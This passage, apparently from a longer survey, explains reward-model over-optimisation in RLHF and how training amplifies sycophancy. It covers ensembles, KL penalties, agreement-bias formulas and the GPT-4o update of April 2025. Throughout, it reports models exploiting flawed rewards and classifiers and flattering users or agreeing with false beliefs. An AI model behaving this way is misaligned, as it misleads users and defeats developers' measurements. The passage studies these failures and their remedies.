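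If p is 1%, then 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and 10 million allow 4.9σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about a quarter. The formula also suggests letting the policy move until its KL divergence equals the logarithm, which is 7.6 for 100,000 comparisons. Stopping earlier gives up possible gains, and going further risks over-optimisation without raising the limit.

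The researchers tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the true reward. As predicted, the highest true reward from best-of-n sampling grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

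The pattern persisted when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. Noise could still do harm, because the test concerned the shape of the growth, and in the theory the guaranteed gain depends on how noisy the labels are. The noise also followed the Bradley–Terry model, so most of the changed labels were on pairs close in quality.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

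A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor guide for training. If it gives the policy's answers almost equal scores, reinforcement learning hardly changes the policy. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. The push towards the better one is proportional to the difference in their rewards, so a gap of 0.01 pushes the policy 50 times less than a gap of 0.5.

Rescaling all the rewards does not necessarily fix this. A reward model might give −1 to gibberish and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 to the three answers the policy writes. Its ranking is perfect, but most of its range separates good answers from gibberish the policy never writes.

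*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own answers. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The paper also proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every ranking wrong. In the proof, the inaccurate model scores one very good answer much higher than all the others.

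They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, treating an existing reward model as the true reward. The table shows four of the rewards, adjusted to the same overall scale.

| Reward used in training | Variance over the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers in an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
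| Learned from the existing dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with smaller differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward in the last row raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. One learned reward worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

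Reward variance before training predicted the rise in true reward during the first pass through the data better than accuracy did. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with that rise, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that accuracy does harm. In a second experiment, training with a public reward model that had high variance but poor accuracy raised that model's score the most, without a matching rise in true reward.

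The best reward model also depends on the policy, because two policies can write different answers, and on how the reward model is used. In best-of-n sampling, only the ranking of answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

### Limiting drift and collecting fresh labels

The penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces over-optimisation mainly by stopping the policy earlier. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward at a given KL divergence was no higher with the penalty than without it. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but errors in the learned reward still affect the direction in which the policy moves. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

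Tien and colleagues tried a different kind of drift penalty. They trained a classifier to distinguish the recordings from a policy's new behaviour, and subtracted its estimate of the difference from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths helped, and performance got worse, apparently because the robot learned to exploit the classifier as well. Since the classifier stayed fixed while the policy changed, this result is only weak evidence against the usual KL penalty, which needs no classifier.

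Another remedy is to label the policy's new behaviour and retrain the reward model. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training, and it prevented failures like the endless volley in Pong. But it did not fix the robots' behaviour in the study by Tien and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers added comparisons involving ten new recordings from the latest policy, then continued training both the reward model and the policy. The robots still performed poorly, even though the reward model's test error stayed very low.

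*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of running four rounds of labelling and training on small language models, with a larger reward model supplying the labels. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original model, the true score after four rounds stayed positive even at high divergence. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

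Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. In their formula, k rounds covering the same total distance add b × d × ln k to the final true reward, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

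### Ensembles and their shared mistakes

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If they learned different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal an unreliable score. Suppose three reward models score a correct answer at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and an answer with invented references at 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 1.0 and 1.1, so a policy trained on the average would still learn to invent references. Using the lowest score gives 0.9 and 0.1, which puts the correct answer first. Subtracting half the variance from the average also works, giving about 1.0 and 0.2.

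*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models trained on labels from a larger one. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final true reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance from the average prevented over-optimisation with either set of labels, but averaging alone prevented it only with clean labels.

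In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also took a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles of reward models after testing them on human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order or sample of data they saw. Their accuracy on held-out labels typically varied by about a percentage point or less. But two models with different initial language training disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best, both for summaries and for chat. Optimising a policy increased the disagreement.

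Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members had separate language training. On one summarisation task, the summaries they chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that shared this training and 85% for single reward models. Larger reward models judged these comparisons and may have shared some of the ensembles' mistakes.

Even the best ensembles missed errors that all their members made. In the chat data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another that rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. The members of an ensemble tend to disagree about examples near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the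 same wrong direction. If five reward models had all been trained mainly on examples of the spoon approaching from the front, they might well all score positions further back more highly.

Training a separate language model for each member of an ensemble takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including several small output layers on one shared network and averaging the parameters of several reward models. The members of such ensembles have more in common, so they probably also share more mistakes. Wolf and colleagues averaged reward models from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using the latest one.

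### Discounting uncertain reward

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two measures of uncertainty: disagreement within an ensemble that estimates the long-term value of each action, and disagreement among annotators. The more uncertain an action is by either measure, the less its reward counts in training. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way exploited a faulty reward up to 93.6% less often. Safety violations stayed near zero when annotation noise rose from 10% to 30%.

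These tests used simulated annotators. The method also assumes that the reward can be badly wrong only where measured uncertainty is high. The chatbot that overused lists is a counterexample, because its reward models agreed with one another despite the error. The method would also miss wrong labels that all favour the same kind of answer.

Discounting, like the cautious scores described earlier, could work against a minority with a lot to gain, such as the students who need college grants.

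## How a small bias toward agreement grows in training

An ensemble of reward models can't detect a bias that all its members learned from the same labels. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them, may come partly from such a bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the labels.

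### Evidence in the labels

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed in each of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using 23 features such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's views. A simple model based on these features predicted 71% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance that annotators would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

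The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for fuller answers. Human annotators also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The test was demanding because the annotators had no internet access and each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

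Agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how agreeable each response was. The two responses were equally agreeable in most comparisons in two of the three datasets, and in 40% of comparisons in the third. When they differed, annotators chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

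Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the results depended on the dataset. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable response 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3 points in Anthropic's data and −2 points in Community Alignment. The bias is therefore not a fixed feature of human judgement, and developers may be able to reduce it by changing who labels the responses and what they are asked to judge.

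### How training multiplies the bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such a bias worse. They start from the earlier formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(η r). Let g be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. For any one prompt,

change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(g, exp(η r)) / Z

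The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses, and Z is the average of exp(η r) over them. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when responses that show it have a higher average exp(η r) than responses that don't. If agreeing responses tend to score well for any reason, training makes agreement more common, even if the reward model doesn't represent agreement as such.

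If p is the starting model's frequency of agreement, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(η r) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among correcting ones.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.41. For simplicity, all agreeing answers have this reward and all correcting ones have a reward of 0. At η = 5, m₁ is 1.5⁵ = 7.59 and m₀ is 1. Z is 0.3 × 7.59 + 0.7 = 2.98, and the change is

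0.3 × 0.7 × 6.59 / 2.98 = 0.46

Agreement rises from 30% to about 76%, well above the 60% of comparisons that agreeing answers won. The table shows results for weaker biases and other optimisation strengths.

| Comparisons won by agreeing answers | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 33% | 35% | 44% | 59% |
| 56% | 35% | 41% | 59% | 83% |
| 60% | 39% | 49% | 76% | 96% |

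This differs from ordinary over-optimisation, because the reward model has learned the annotators' preferences perfectly.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little effect where the starting model is already certain. With the same 60% bias and η = 5, agreement rises only from 1% to 7%, or from 0.1% to 0.8%. A model that already agrees 99% of the time can hardly agree more often. A model that is sure of a fact is therefore fairly safe from this effect, provided it stays sure when the user disagrees. But stronger optimisation can overcome anything short of complete certainty. At η = 20, agreement would rise from 0.1% to 77%.

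Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, except that only the ranking of the responses matters. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, the system would give a correction only when all n samples were corrections. With a starting agreement rate of 30%, picking the best of four samples would raise agreement to 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

### When most annotators prefer agreement but the average reward does not

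At low optimisation strength, agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues proved that agreeing responses can have a lower average reward even when annotators usually prefer them. The reward gap depends on the log-odds of each preference, so a few agreeing responses that annotators strongly reject can outweigh many that they slightly prefer.

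For example, suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are blatant flattery and beat a correction only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1% = 54% of comparisons overall. Relative to a correction, the tactful answers have a reward of 0.41 and the blatant ones have a reward of ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60. The average is

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09

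so very light training would make agreement slightly rarer. This is little protection in practice. Once η passes about 0.1, training has removed enough of the blatant flattery for the tactful agreement to dominate. At η = 5, total agreement rises from 30% to about 75%, nearly as high as before.

Rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction too. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3, perhaps because it is unusually eloquent. Corrections then have an average reward 0.7 higher than agreeing answers. At η = 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 26%, but at η = 2 it rises to 71%. A developer who tested the model only after light training would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

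These examples assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. If they don't, the fitted rewards may not match the average log-odds, and Shapira and colleagues give an example where the two have opposite signs. They also proved that a large enough bias still gives agreeing answers a higher average reward. If the probability of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one, real or predicted, is always between 10% and 90%, and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the average reward gap can be smaller than the average log-odds by at most 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22. Average log-odds of 0.41 would therefore guarantee an average reward gap of at least 0.18.

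### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". They instructed a language model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

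The researchers then tested whether this bias predicted behaviour. They sampled n answers from a different language model and selected the one the reward model scored highest. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, although this comparison covered only one pair of models.

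The best-of-n result is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the 30–40% figure is a less certain measure of how often reward models favour agreement. The instructions called for support in agreeing answers and accuracy in correcting ones, so the two groups could also differ in tone, confidence or length, and the researchers did not control for this. Some prompts contained no factual error, such as a question about the model's favourite colour that suggested blue. The reward models were also much smaller than those leading developers probably use.

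Since the tilt favoured correction on most prompts, training can reduce sycophancy in some situations while increasing it in others. This fits Sharma and colleagues' mixed results with the Claude 2 reward model. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, the assistant repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on their arguments. The two tests used different starting models and prompts, which can change the covariance even when the reward model is the same. The assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

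### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, they set

λ = max{0, (1/η) ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the main example, m₁/m₀ is 1.5⁵ and η is 5, so the penalty λ is ln 1.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with eloquent agreement, λ is zero at η = 0.5 but 0.86 at η = 2, so a penalty chosen for light training would be too small for stronger training.

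The policy trained with this penalty is the closest, by KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty is meant to preserve the other benefits of training, not to remove all sycophancy. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, so does the corrected one. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

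The method needs software that can detect when the user's belief is false and when a response agrees with it. False beliefs are hard to detect where the truth is disputed. Agreement can also be hard to detect, because a response can endorse a belief by mentioning only the facts that support it or by failing to object. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a paper on a related reward design, tries to catch some of these cases by also penalising hedged answers that agree with everything.

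Training reinforces the agreeing answers that the detector misses. If the detector in the main example misses one agreeing answer in five, these undetected answers make up 6% of the starting model's responses. They keep their full reward, so at η = 5 they grow to 33% of responses, and total agreement rises to 50%. The penalty still helps, because agreement would reach 76% without it, but the detector misses most of the sycophancy that remains. A developer who used the same detector to check the result would measure agreement at only 17%, below the 24% detected at the start.

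Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. That result supports the general approach, but it doesn't show that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

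The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

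The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI describes this explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

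A calculation with invented numbers shows how an added signal could have this effect. Suppose the main reward favours corrections by 0.4 and user ratings favour agreement by 1. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, corrections lead by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.12. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.16. With η = 5 and a starting rate of 30%, agreement falls to 19% in the first case and rises to 49% in the second. A useful signal can therefore become harmful when its weight increases, even if the ratings themselves don't change.

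Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because they come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such labels favour agreement more than labels from independent annotators do, since people who hold a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena users, who judge answers to their own prompts, show a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, which is consistent with this conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

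A 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, gives more direct evidence that users like being told they are right. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that 11 AI models, including GPT-5, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people preferred the sycophantic models, although a single exchange with one made them up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that a more neutral tone made no difference. As with the shopping chatbots, immediate ratings could therefore reward harmful advice.

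OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as its training signal. The few users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

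### Annotators under strain

Annotators' working conditions may also affect their labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. This differs from the bias that Shapira and colleagues studied, because a response can comfort users without agreeing with their beliefs.

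Suppose strain affects 20% of labels, and raises the chance that an annotator picks the more comforting of two responses from 50% to 65%. Overall, annotators then pick it 53% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response, training at η = 5 raises the more comforting one's share from 50% to 65%. Hiring more annotators who work under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and might not make the estimate much more precise. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels give about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

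Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce would not expose the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for changes in people's choices as they spend more time on the task or see more distressing prompts. Outsiders rarely have such records, so the researchers also designed an audit of trained models. It would collect at least five responses to each of 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic experiences, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Software would measure how early each response offers comfort and how much comfort it gives compared with practical advice. If the hypothesis is right, the bias toward comfort should be strong on prompts about distress and largely absent on neutral ones.

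There is no direct evidence yet that this happens. Studies of content moderators have documented psychological strain, but much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses. The planned pilot would check whether the audit's measurements work by applying them to three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. Even a clear pattern would not show that strain caused it, since a developer might have deliberately trained a model to be comforting. To test whether strain was the cause, researchers would need annotators' records or a controlled experiment.

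### AI judges and recent models

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight could avoid annotators' biases, but an AI judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the rules for social harmony, the judge should favour responses that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is wrong.

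The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each set of rules, and again with rules that favoured the opposite value. They measured how often the model agreed when it should have objected. The average difference between the two versions grew throughout training:

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1.7 |
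| 1,000 | 3.0 |

By the end of training, the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify a bias in the judge's instructions, but it doesn't show how often ordinary instructions contain one.

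Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. It averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the 2026 tests, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made every model more sycophantic. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The users were synthetic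 and the messages were designed to be difficult, so these rates don't measure how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use.
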